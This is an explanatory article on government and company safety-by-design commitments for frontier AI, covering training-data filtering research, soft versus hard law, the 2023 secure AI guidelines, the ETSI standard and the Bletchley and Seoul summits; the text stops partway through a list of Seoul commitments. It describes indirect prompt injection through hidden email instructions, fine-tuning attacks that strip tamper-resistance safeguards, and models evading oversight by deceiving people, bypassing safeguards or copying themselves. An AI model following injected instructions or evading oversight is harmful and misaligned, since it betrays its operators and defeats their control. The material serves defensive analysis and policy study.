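# Safety-by-design commitments between governments on frontier AI

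## What a safety-by-design commitment is, and how to read one

A safety-by-design commitment on frontier AI is a promise by governments or companies to deal with the hazards of a very capable AI model while its makers are still deciding how to build it. Since 2023, governments have made such promises in joint statements, guidelines and agreements. Most of these texts create no legal duty, and the same phrase can mean a detailed engineering requirement in one and very little in another.

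A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. New releases change which models qualify, so a text about frontier models covers different models each year. The developer is the company or body that trains the model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, first using a huge body of text (pretraining) and then using smaller sets of examples and feedback that shape its responses (post-training). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further (fine-tuning).

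Training is one stage of a lifecycle that runs from design through training, testing, internal use, release and operation to withdrawal. Developers' own staff use new models before the public does, so a commitment that starts at release does not cover that period.

Safety by design means that developers address hazards through their choices before and during training, not only through measures added afterwards. Secure by design applies the same idea to attack, theft and tampering. Writers on AI often use "safety by design" more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes it as an approach that centres user safety in the development of products. That description suits household appliances better than frontier models, whose worst misuses would mostly hurt people who had never used them. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, use the term much more broadly, including the monitoring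 of running systems, independent verification and governance in their "safety-by-design assurance architecture". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates the design of a system from its control after deployment. This distinction is worth keeping because, if a commitment covers every measure at every stage, readers cannot tell whether anything was done at the design stage.

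### From chemical plants to data protection

On 1 June 1974, an explosion at a chemical plant near the English village of Flixborough killed 28 people and seriously injured 36 more. A hasty change to the equipment may well have caused it, and the managers who approved the change had overlooked the mechanical engineering. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, drew a lesson from the accident in his 1978 paper "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He argued that a company should ask whether a hazard needs to be there before spending money to control it. A plant that keeps only a small stock of a toxic liquid can leak only a small amount, even if its valves fail. Engineers now call this approach inherently *safer* design, rather than inherently safe design, because no process is perfectly safe.

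Safety engineers turned this preference into a ranking. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the standards bodies ISO and IEC put inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for use, such as manuals and warnings, last. A guard can jam or be removed, and a warning works only on people who read it. The same paper tries to extend the ranking to frontier AI, putting measures on the data first, then the model, the system around it and finally the wider ecosystem, though this order is so far based more on analogy than on measurement.

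Lawmakers took up the idea in data protection. Article 25 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the GDPR, is titled *Data protection by design and by default*. It requires the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, to adopt measures such as replacing names with codes. It is a design rule because the duty applies "at the time of the determination of the means for processing", while the controller is still choosing its system. The duty applies again during the processing itself.

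The wording is soft in other places. The measures need only be "appropriate", and the controller may take into account the state of the art and the cost. Many controllers also buy their software, so the duty may not reach the people who design it. Before the Article applied, the legal scholar Lee Bygrave predicted in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017) that its flaws, including poor incentives, would probably limit its effect on how engineers develop systems. A binding design duty therefore may not change how systems are designed.

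### What "design" covers in a model

The earliest choice is the training data. A developer can leave out text on a dangerous subject so that the model never learns it, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most frontier labs do at least some basic filtering. The next choice is the training objective, which is what the training process rewards. A developer can decide, for example, whether to reward a model for carrying out long tasks without supervision. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the most radical option, which is to avoid independent, general agency altogether and build AI purely for gaining knowledge.

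Other choices concern the environment around the training run. Containment means training and testing the model on computers with no open route to the internet or to the developer's other systems. It matters most for models that use software tools to pursue a goal, since Lu and Bengio observe that these models can find routes and take actions that nobody anticipated or authorised. Protecting the weights is the main part of secure by design, because a thief who copies them has the whole model. The developer also has to build in a way to shut the model down. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), companies that joined the Paris Call of November 2026 committed to providing ways to interrupt their models.

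Finally, a developer or a government can decide in advance what would be too dangerous by setting a risk threshold, a level of capability or risk at which stronger safeguards or a halt become mandatory. Several developers publish their thresholds, tests and safeguards in a document called a safety framework. Setting a threshold before training helps because there is not yet a finished, expensive model waiting for release.

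Filters and access limits are added after a model is trained. A filter is a separate program that screens what users type or what the model returns, and an access limit restricts who may use the model and for what. Both depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. If somebody steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, the new holder can run the model without the filter. The advantage of a filter is that the developer can change it quickly, whereas changing the pretraining data means training the model again.

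### An example: help with a biological weapon

Suppose a developer wants to keep a model from giving serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. It can filter the training data to keep the relevant knowledge out of the weights, train the model to refuse requests for such help, or add filters that block dangerous questions and answers.

Refusal training is partly design and partly add-on. It happens during training, but it leaves the model's knowledge in place and adds a response that is easily removed. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer, consistently undo existing techniques for making models resist tampering. They test whether filtering the training data works better.

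The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, which is an AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks). The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One model trained on all the text. For the others, the team first removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

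The filter has two stages. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the hazardous topics, and any training document with at least two of those terms went to a small classifier, a program that judged its content. More than 91 per cent of pretraining documents skipped the second stage, and the filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. For pretraining in both main variants, however, the team removed every document flagged by the list, 8.42 per cent of the total, and used the classifier only on the last 50 billion tokens of one variant.

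The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions, as a fairly harmless proxy for the ability to help build a weapon, which they did not measure. The set is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 for blind guessing. So the team removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also built a harder version that never shows the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

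More importantly, the filtered models remained substantially resistant to tampering when the team fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of hazardous-topic text over 10,000 steps. The team estimates that they outperformed the best post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten. It compared them with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material and had ranked highest for tamper resistance in earlier tests. Circuit breaking wore off quickly even under harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text, which left the filtered models unchanged.

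However, the filtered models answered well when the team put a relevant scientific abstract into the prompt. Circuit breaking helped, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can look up such text could read it without the model, so the model may provide little extra help.

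O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount. Anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, and their own attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. Good training text may be scarcer than computing power, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. The models were also small and text-only, and the team trained them only until they passed 50 per cent on the original test. The result also seems specific to precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. Filtering does not reliably remove propensities, such as a readiness to comply with harmful requests, and a developer worried that a model will deceive its operators has no obvious set of documents to remove.

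Later experiments extended this approach, using even smaller models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression of the unwanted subject during pretraining. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to reach the level of an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. The test used a model with 1 billion parameters, and medical knowledge stood in for the unwanted subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested another way of removing knowledge on models of at most 254 million parameters, orders of magnitude below frontier size, and presents it as one layer of defence among several. Filtering out whole documents also removes good science, because hazardous passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, according to the work on token-level filtering.

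Filtering hazardous material out of training data is promising and takes little compute, but nobody has shown publicly how it performs on a frontier model. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, several frontier developers had mentioned filtering such material, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked.

That silence is where the wording of a promise starts to matter. Here is the same aim in three invented wordings.

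- As a principle: "Developers should design frontier models so that they do not help anyone to make biological weapons."
- As a voluntary commitment: "From our next model onwards, we will filter hazardous biology out of our training data, test the model before release, and hold it back if it crosses the threshold in our safety framework."
- As a legal duty: "Before training begins, a developer shall submit its filtering plan to the regulator. It shall not release the model until evaluators whom the regulator appoints have found it below the threshold in the annex. The regulator may halt training and may fine a developer in breach."

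A minister could sign the principle immediately. The voluntary commitment gives outsiders something to look for, but the company making it also sets the threshold. The legal duty, the same kind of text as the EU's AI Act, requires someone to define "hazardous biology" in terms a court can apply, which is hard because vaccine researchers need many of the same facts. O'Brien and colleagues set this problem aside by using an existing benchmark as their target, but a legislator could not do that.

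### The objection from unknown failures

Filtering worked in that example because everybody knew in advance which subject to worry about. The main objection to safety by design for frontier models is that people usually don't know this in advance.

1. To design a hazard out of something, people must know the hazard before they build it.
2. Developers discover many of a frontier model's abilities, and many of its ways of failing, only after they have trained it.
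3. So at the design stage they do not know many of the hazards that they would have to design out.
4. A promise of safety by design therefore covers the hazards that people already expect, and gives false comfort about the rest.

The second premise has good support. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) criticizes developers for building powerful systems with unknown safety properties and determining those properties only after development or use. Even controlling the data does not fully determine what a model can do. The paper on token-level filtering notes that researchers got an early language model to produce basic French, although its training data had seemed to contain none.

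The first premise is weaker. It holds for Kletz's kind of design, where an engineer removes a particular chemical, and for data filtering, where a developer removes a particular subject from the training data. Containment, protected weights and a working means of shutdown are exceptions, because they limit the damage from a failure that nobody foresaw. A defender of safety by design can cite these measures, but they would all count as guards in the engineers' ranking, one level below the inherently safe design that gives the phrase its appeal.

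The usual reply is that people can still design the process even if nobody can specify the outcome. A developer can decide before training where it will pause to test, which results would stop the run, and who has the authority to stop it. The *Evaluation Framework* paper goes furthest and calls for developers of the most powerful systems to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe) at the design stage, before development starts.

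Other industries have methods for this, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) recommends using three of them in sequence over the development lifecycle. The first analyses the early concept, the second looks for unsafe control actions, such as a stop order that arrives too late, and the third studies how ordinary variations in several tasks can combine into a failure. Because all three examine the organisation around the model as well as the model itself, they can begin before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

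The reply is sound, but its own supporters acknowledge its limits. The systems-thinking study does not rank the hazards it finds, because frontier developers publish no operational data from which to estimate how often things go wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as an open question when safety cases suit risks that are this uncertain and hard to model. A pause for testing helps only if the tests reveal the dangerous ability, and they will miss an ability that nobody thinks to test for. O'Brien and colleagues state that attacks like theirs give a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

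An outsider can check a government's promise to test models at set points, against set thresholds, with a named person able to halt the training run. If the government instead promises that models "will be safe", nobody can verify that on the day of signing.

### Why governments choose texts without legal force

Governments tend to sign vaguer commitments. A political declaration is a statement by governments that creates expectations but no legal duty. A binding obligation is a duty under a law or treaty in force, with a legal consequence for a breach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) surveys international AI instruments and lists only one treaty, which binds the states that ratify it once enough of them have done so. It classes the rest as soft law.

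Scholars of international relations use a finer scale than binding and non-binding. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, adopt the scale that Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal set out in 2000. Hard law combines a legal obligation, precise rules, and the delegation of power to a third party who interprets and applies them. An arrangement becomes softer if any of these is weakened. A treaty can therefore be formally binding and still soft if its terms are so vague that each state decides for itself what they require, or if no outside body has the power to check compliance.

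Abbott and Snidal argue that states often have good reasons to choose softer commitments. Non-binding texts are easier to negotiate and need no ratification vote at home. They intrude less on sovereignty in sensitive fields and let states adjust as they learn. They also accommodate governments with different legal systems and interests, so more states can join. Companies, which cannot sign treaties, can sign them too. Some defenders add that governments promise more when they need not fear enforcement.

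Most of this applies to frontier AI. The facts are uncertain, the politics are sensitive, and rules can go out of date quickly. A treaty that prescribed the data filter of August 2025 would already look outdated compared with *DETER*, which appeared fifteen months later. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) finds that soft law on AI, including technical standards and certification schemes, has grown far faster than hard law, but that this growth has produced overlapping and competing texts. Soft law also doesn't automatically attract wide membership. At the Paris summit of February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to join a non-binding declaration.

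One argument against soft commitments is that binding ones are more credible, because a state that breaks them risks legal sanctions and a greater loss of reputation. Treaties can also become part of national law, where citizens and courts can use them, and can set up bodies to monitor compliance and interpret unclear terms. Abbott and Snidal argue that states turn to hard law when the gains from cooperation are large and cheating is tempting and does serious harm. This applies to frontier AI too, since a developer that skips a slow safety step may gain a lead over one that takes it. The theory therefore gives no single answer, because uncertainty about the facts favours soft texts while the incentive to defect favours hard ones. Which matters more probably depends on how much governments think they already know about the danger.

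Some lawyers reject the category of soft law altogether. Jan Klabbers, whom Shaffer and Pollack cite, holds that law cannot be more or less binding, and remarks that soft violations would presumably bring soft sanctions. He also fears that soft law gives officials a smokescreen. Shaffer and Pollack worry instead that where powerful states disagree, governments may promote a soft text to undermine a hard one. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food.

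Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance and effectiveness is probably the most useful one in that literature for reading AI commitments. Signatories comply when their conduct matches a rule, but the rule is effective only if it changed their conduct. Signatories who promise what they already do will therefore comply fully without changing anything. Company commitments make this easy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that frontier labs design their own commitments, define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and revise the result unilaterally.

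Soft texts can lead to stronger cooperation. Abbott and Snidal describe three routes: a general framework treaty that gains detail, a small agreement that gains members, and a non-binding text that later becomes law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expresses hope for the third route in AI. But Abbott and Snidal also hold that states often want a soft text for its own sake, so a declaration is best read as a draft treaty only if its signatories have said it is one.

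### Six questions

A document's label is therefore a poor guide to its strength. Six questions are a better guide: whom the text binds, what it requires, what standard applies, when it takes effect, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. The answers for the three wordings on biological weapons are below.

| Question | Principle | Voluntary commitment | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
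| Whom does it bind? | Nobody | The company, by its word only | Every developer under the law |
| To do what? | Design models that do not help | Filter, test, hold back a model over the threshold | Submit a plan, pass an outside test before release |
| By what standard? | None | The company's own threshold | The threshold in the annex |
| From when? | No date | The next model | Before training begins |
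| Who checks? | Nobody | The company | Evaluators whom the regulator appoints |
| What follows a breach? | Criticism at most | Loss of reputation | A halt to training, or a fine |

Real texts are harder to sort because many international instruments on AI address governments, while companies train the models. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes that UNESCO's recommendation on AI guides companies but is addressed to states. The G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI contains 11 commitments for companies, but, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes, companies have not signed it the way they signed some national commitments.

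Readers need to know both when a commitment takes effect and at what stage of an AI system's lifecycle its duties begin. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, but it applied only from 25 May 2018. A duty to test "before deployment" may begin only after the developer has used the system internally for months. The strongest form of checking is independent evaluation, which means testing by qualified people who do not work for the developer. It helps to know who picks those people and what they are allowed to see.

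The verbs in a commitment are the most misleading guide to its force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 94 requirements with the word "must" and found most of them outside hard law. The same study treats a "should" as enforceable if the issuing body has enforcement powers. On that reading, a "should" from a regulator that can impose fines is stronger than a "must" in a declaration that no one can enforce.

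## The 2023 guidelines for secure AI development

Cyber security agencies were among the first public bodies to give practical advice on making AI secure by design. On 27 November 2023, weeks after the AI summit at Bletchley Park, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which is about twenty pages long. The guidelines cover all machine learning, from spam filters to frontier models.

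Twenty-three bodies from 18 countries endorsed the Guidelines, most of them cyber security or intelligence agencies. They include the American NSA and FBI, France's ANSSI, Germany's BSI, South Korea's National Intelligence Service and Nigeria's information technology agency. The list includes agencies from every G7 country but none from China. According to the NCSC press release *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, the agencies "endorse and co-seal" the Guidelines. No head of government signed, and a cyber security agency cannot commit its country to pass a law.

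The guidelines are only recommendations, and the agencies supply the text "as is" and accept no liability for its use. Alejandro Mayorkas, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, nevertheless called the document "an historic agreement that developers must invest in". CISA (2023) presented it as a complement to the voluntary commitments that AI companies had already made in the United States. Seventeen organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, contributed to the drafting, but this did not commit them to following the guidelines.

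The agencies wrote mainly for companies that build products on a model that someone else hosts, such as a bank that buys access to a chatbot. Frontier developers are a secondary audience, though one principle applies to them directly. The agencies want suppliers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain, because customers usually cannot see inside the components they buy. A supplier that cannot remove a risk should tell its customers what they are accepting.

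### The four parts

The Guidelines follow the lifecycle of an AI system in four parts. Secure design covers the decisions a team makes before it builds anything. Secure development covers suppliers, records of data and models, and the shortcuts programmers take under pressure and must fix later. Secure deployment covers protecting the model and the computers it runs on, planning for incidents, and testing before release. Secure operation and maintenance covers monitoring, updates, and sharing lessons with others.

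The agencies advise developers to compute a cryptographic hash of the model's weights as soon as training ends, a step the guidelines list under deployment although it belongs much earlier. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file, so a customer can use it to check that the model was not changed before it reached them. Hashing does not protect the weights from theft.

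The design section has four items. The first is awareness, meaning that senior leaders should understand the threats and developers should have training in writing secure code.

The second is threat modelling, in which a team works out who might attack the system, how they would do it and what would happen if they succeeded. The agencies want the team to consider the effects on users and wider society as well as the company, and to record its decisions. They also want the team to allow for changing threats, since a system becomes a more attractive target as its data becomes more sensitive, and AI makes new automated attacks possible.

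Under the third item, the team weighs security against functionality and performance. It first considers whether the task needs AI at all. If so, it chooses between training its own model, adapting an existing one and paying for access to somebody else's, and it investigates the security of any outside supplier. A downloaded file of weights can carry hidden code that runs when someone opens it, so the team should treat the file as untrusted software, scan it and open it in an isolated environment. The agencies also ask that systems use the safest settings by default and that users opt in to riskier capabilities.

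The last item is the choice of model. The team should consider the model's size and design, the quality and origin of its training data, and whether anyone can interpret its output. It should also consider hardening the model, for example by training it on examples of attacks. The agencies note that simpler, more transparent models may have benefits over large ones that are hard to interpret. This is sensible advice for a bank, but a frontier developer can hardly follow it because its product is a large model.

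The agencies do not say how much performance a team should give up for a given gain in security. Most of the items describe a developer who already behaves well ("you consider", "you assess"), and a company could truthfully report that it had considered a threat and done nothing about it.

### One item in practice

The advice on restricting what an AI component can do has more practical effect. Suppose a company is building an assistant that reads customers' emails and updates their accounts. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, and the model may follow them as if they came from the company. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection.

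A team that followed the Guidelines would list the hostile email as a threat before writing any code, and would assume that such an email will sometimes fool the model. It might let the assistant open only the account of the customer who wrote, and let it draft changes but not make them. Refunds would need a person's approval, and ordinary software outside the model would enforce that rule. An attacker who fooled the model would then get only a bad draft. A team in a hurry would instead give the assistant the same access as a human clerk, launch it, and add a filter for suspicious emails after the first incident.

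Like other forms of containment, the restriction would also limit an assistant that pursued its task in a harmful way, even if nobody had attacked it. So a measure that the agencies recommend against attackers can also protect against the model itself, although they did not write the Guidelines for that purpose.

### What the Guidelines leave out

The agencies want developers to release a model only after a security evaluation that includes red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They place safety and fairness tests "out of scope", so a developer could follow every item without checking whether its model deceives the people who run it. The advice on threat modelling mentions a component that "behaves unexpectedly" but does not develop the point. The agencies set no risk threshold and describe no result that should stop a training run.

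The agencies had good reason to focus the guidelines narrowly on cyber security. They call it a necessary precondition for safety, and for frontier models they are right, because a developer's filters are useless against someone who has stolen the weights. However, security alone does not make a model safe.

The guidelines also cover little about how developers train frontier models. For more detail on choosing a model, the agencies refer readers to the NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, which do not specifically cover reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does, and developers now use this method heavily to train models for long tasks.

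SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the Guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions". This describes the content fairly, since any security engineer would recognise much of it. The agencies' contribution was to agree on one list that others could turn into rules.

### From advice to a standard

On 31 January 2025 the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which builds on the Guidelines. The Code has 13 principles and adds a fifth stage, the secure disposal of models and data, to the Guidelines' four. In a 2024 consultation, 80 per cent of respondents had supported the plan.

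The Code divides the work between developers, the operators who deploy a system, and the custodians of its data. It also replaces descriptions of good behaviour with numbered provisions. In the email example, the Guidelines call for "appropriate restrictions" on the assistant. Under the Code, developers and operators "shall" ensure that an AI system has only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and that somebody has assessed the risk of each. An auditor can check the permissions by comparing them with a list of the system's functions.

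The Code is voluntary, however, so "shall" marks what a company must do to claim that it follows the Code. Other provisions are even weaker. Operators and developers "should" use independent security testers, and operators may weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk. The only provision specifically on keeping weights confidential calls for developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where the weights could be confidential. This gives almost no guidance on how well to protect a frontier model, whose weights a foreign intelligence service might want to steal.

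DSIT always intended the Code to become a formal standard, and announced that it would submit the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose standards companies and governments use well beyond Europe (DSIT, 2025). ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025 and put a revised version to a vote of national standards organisations that autumn. It adopted the revised version as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December, just over two years after the Guidelines were published.

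ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) repeats the Code almost word for word. One definition refers to expectations that "the voluntary Code" has placed on developers. ETSI's drafting rules allow "must" only in quotations, so the strongest verb is again "shall".

The European standard's advantage over the Guidelines is mostly its status. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as their own and withdraw any standards that conflicted with it. A companion document explains how to assess a system against the provisions, and the Guidelines never had an equivalent. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee, claimed in Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) that organisations can now have "full confidence" in AI systems. The standard itself is more cautious, stating that "a higher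 level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite the controls.

### Whether contracts and laws can use it

A contract could cite EN 304 223 today, and the standard encourages this. Under the standard, a company must investigate an outside provider before working with it, and should make sure that the provider follows the standard too. Companies should also check that their contracts with cloud suppliers support compliance. If large customers insisted on these provisions, the standard could spread from buyer to supplier without legislation, and might eventually reach the frontier developers whose models are at the top of the supply chain.

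Lawmakers have used an ETSI standard in this way before. According to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, Australia's rules for smart devices, which took effect on 4 March 2026, oblige manufacturers to meet requirements based on an earlier ETSI standard, EN 303 645. The precedent is encouraging, but rules for frontier models would need to be more complex than those for smart devices.

EN 304 223 has no such law behind it yet. It notes that developers and operators may count as providers or deployers under the EU's AI Act, but it lists the Act among the references that a company does not need in order to conform. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives and regulations. By contrast, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that vendors will have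 to meet the 17 proposed standards under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. Legislators passed that Act before standards bodies filled in the detail, whereas in AI security the detailed standard has come first.

Evidence of uptake is scarce. The agencies have spread the advice, for example through the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2024), a translation into Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea. But there is no clear public sign that a law, public tender or contract cites EN 304 223, or that a frontier developer has let an outsider assess its models against it. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in January 2026 that the British ministry was still trying to broaden adoption. In DSIT's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), the ministry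 had also promised to update its Code to match the ETSI standard, but the page showed no update by May 2026.

The route has so far produced a standard but no law that cites it. It is too early to call this a failure, since the deadline for national adoption passed only in the autumn of 2026. Even if a law did cite the standard, it would require only protection against attackers. The British government seems to have recognised this limit from the start, because the minister who announced the Code told the UK Parliament about separate legislation planned for the most powerful AI systems.

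### The Five Eyes call of June 2026

The 2023 Guidelines treated AI mainly as something to protect. On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies that had published them warned about what attackers could do with AI. The agencies were all from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their heads expected frontier models to transform both hacking and defence within months.

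Secure by design, the Five Eyes agency heads wrote, "must become standard practice – not an aspiration". The sentence suggests that in their view it was not yet standard practice, two and a half years after the Guidelines, although they were writing about software in general. They addressed the call to business leaders, including vendors, and listed five actions:

- connect fewer systems to the outside world
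- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive support
- tighten control over who has access
- rehearse the response to an attack

These are mostly steps that potential victims can take. The agency heads asked nothing specific of the companies that train frontier models, and they cited neither the Guidelines nor EN 304 223, where vendors could have learned what "secure by design" requires. CNA's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* called the statement "light on details" and said it mostly repeated core advice.

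Earlier in June, according to the same report, CISA had taken the much firmer step of cutting to three days the time US government officials have to deal with serious vulnerabilities in their networks, citing the threat from AI. CISA could impose that deadline because it has authority over those networks, but it has no comparable authority over the design of a frontier model.

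## The Bletchley and Seoul summits, 2023 and 2024

The British government hosted the first international summit on the safety of frontier AI at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, a few weeks before the cyber security agencies released their guidelines. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a political declaration there. South Korea and the United Kingdom held a second summit, known as the Seoul summit, partly online on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen AI companies made promises of their own at the Seoul summit.

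None of the texts from either summit creates a legal duty. They differ in who is expected to act, which is usually clear from the verbs.

### Who is responsible under the Bletchley Declaration

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the governments affirm, recognise, welcome, note, encourage and resolve, but they never use the word "commit". Their affirmation that AI "should be designed, developed, deployed, and used, in a manner that is safe" only states a belief. It lists design first but leaves open who is responsible for it.

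In its only use of "must", the Bletchley Declaration says that safety "must be considered across the AI lifecycle", but it does not name who must consider it. It then says that those who develop unusually powerful frontier systems "have a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems". This is the heaviest duty in the declaration, and it falls on companies, none of which signed it. The governments suggest safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures" as ways to meet this responsibility. A developer could run all those tests on a finished model without having made any design choices for safety.

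The governments apply "resolve", the strongest verb in the text, to their own cooperation. They resolve to work together on frontier risks, to support a network of scientific research and to keep talking. They also put "building respective risk-based policies" on their agenda, while accepting that national approaches may differ. A government with no plans to regulate could endorse all of this without changing those plans.

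The declaration is more valuable as a shared account of the risks. The governments, including those of the United States and China, accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or loss of control. They also accepted that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. This is close to the second premise of the objection from unknown failures.

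### The statement on testing

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and the leaders of several companies discussed testing. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. China was not part of the group. The UK government, as host, summed up the outcome in a chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023).

The governments in this group "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models developed in their countries. This is much more precise than the declaration because it specifies the government concerned (that of the country where the developer is based), the task (evaluation by outsiders) and the time (before and after deployment). The verb "recognise" is weak, however, because it does not commit a government to performing the role. The governments also left open what they should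 do if a developer refuses access or a test reveals a dangerous ability.

The public expected more than the chair's statement from Bletchley promised. In the statement, the companies accept a responsibility to test their own models and express an ambition to collaborate, but they make no firm promise of access to their models. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four major developers agreed during the Bletchley summit to open their models to testing before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's new AI Safety Institute that access.

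### The government texts from Seoul

The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. The Australian government reprinted it with two related texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The "particularly strong responsibility" of developers in the Bletchley Declaration became a "particular responsibility" in Seoul. The leaders also "note" the promises that companies made at the summit, a word diplomats use to acknowledge a text without necessarily endorsing it. In an annex, the leaders said they intended to coordinate research on AI safety, which led to a network of AI safety institutes.

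Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement the next day. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not join this statement. Mexico and New Zealand joined it without having endorsed the declaration.

The ministers were more specific about the dangers, naming two kinds of ability that could pose severe risks. A model might give meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, bypassing its safeguards or copying itself without permission.

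The ministers in Seoul were less specific about what governments would do. At Bletchley, governments had recognised a role in "seeing that" external evaluations take place. In Seoul, they recognised a role in "promoting credible external evaluations", and only for models that could pose severe risks. They also recognised a role in establishing frameworks for managing risk, but limited it to "commercially or publicly available" models. On a plain reading, this leaves out a model that only the developer's own staff use, even though a model could start evading oversight at that stage.

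The best-known part of the ministerial statement concerns risk thresholds. The ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. A government could meet these terms just by taking part in discussions.

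The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made the ministers' statement sound firmer than it was. It said countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, but the ministers did not write that the thresholds would be shared, or that anything would have to stop when a model crossed one. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, was more exact in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. She said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together on thresholds where risks become severe.

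The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no shared thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to join its declaration. There is no clear public sign that the 27 governments ever put forward a joint proposal. The lack of shared thresholds also weakened the promises that companies had made in Seoul. The companies had agreed that their own thresholds should align with relevant international agreements, and there was now very little on frontier models to align with.

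### What the companies promised

In Seoul the companies used the word "commit" for safety, while the ministers called themselves "committed" only to supporting innovation, AI education and advances in the technology. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* listed sixteen signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including most of the leading American developers, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later, but Alibaba and DeepSeek, two important Chinese developers, never signed.

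Each company undertook to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The full text, of which there is a copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four contain most of the substance:

- assess the risks of a model across its lifecycle
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated
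- explain how mitigations will keep the risks within those thresholds
- set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold

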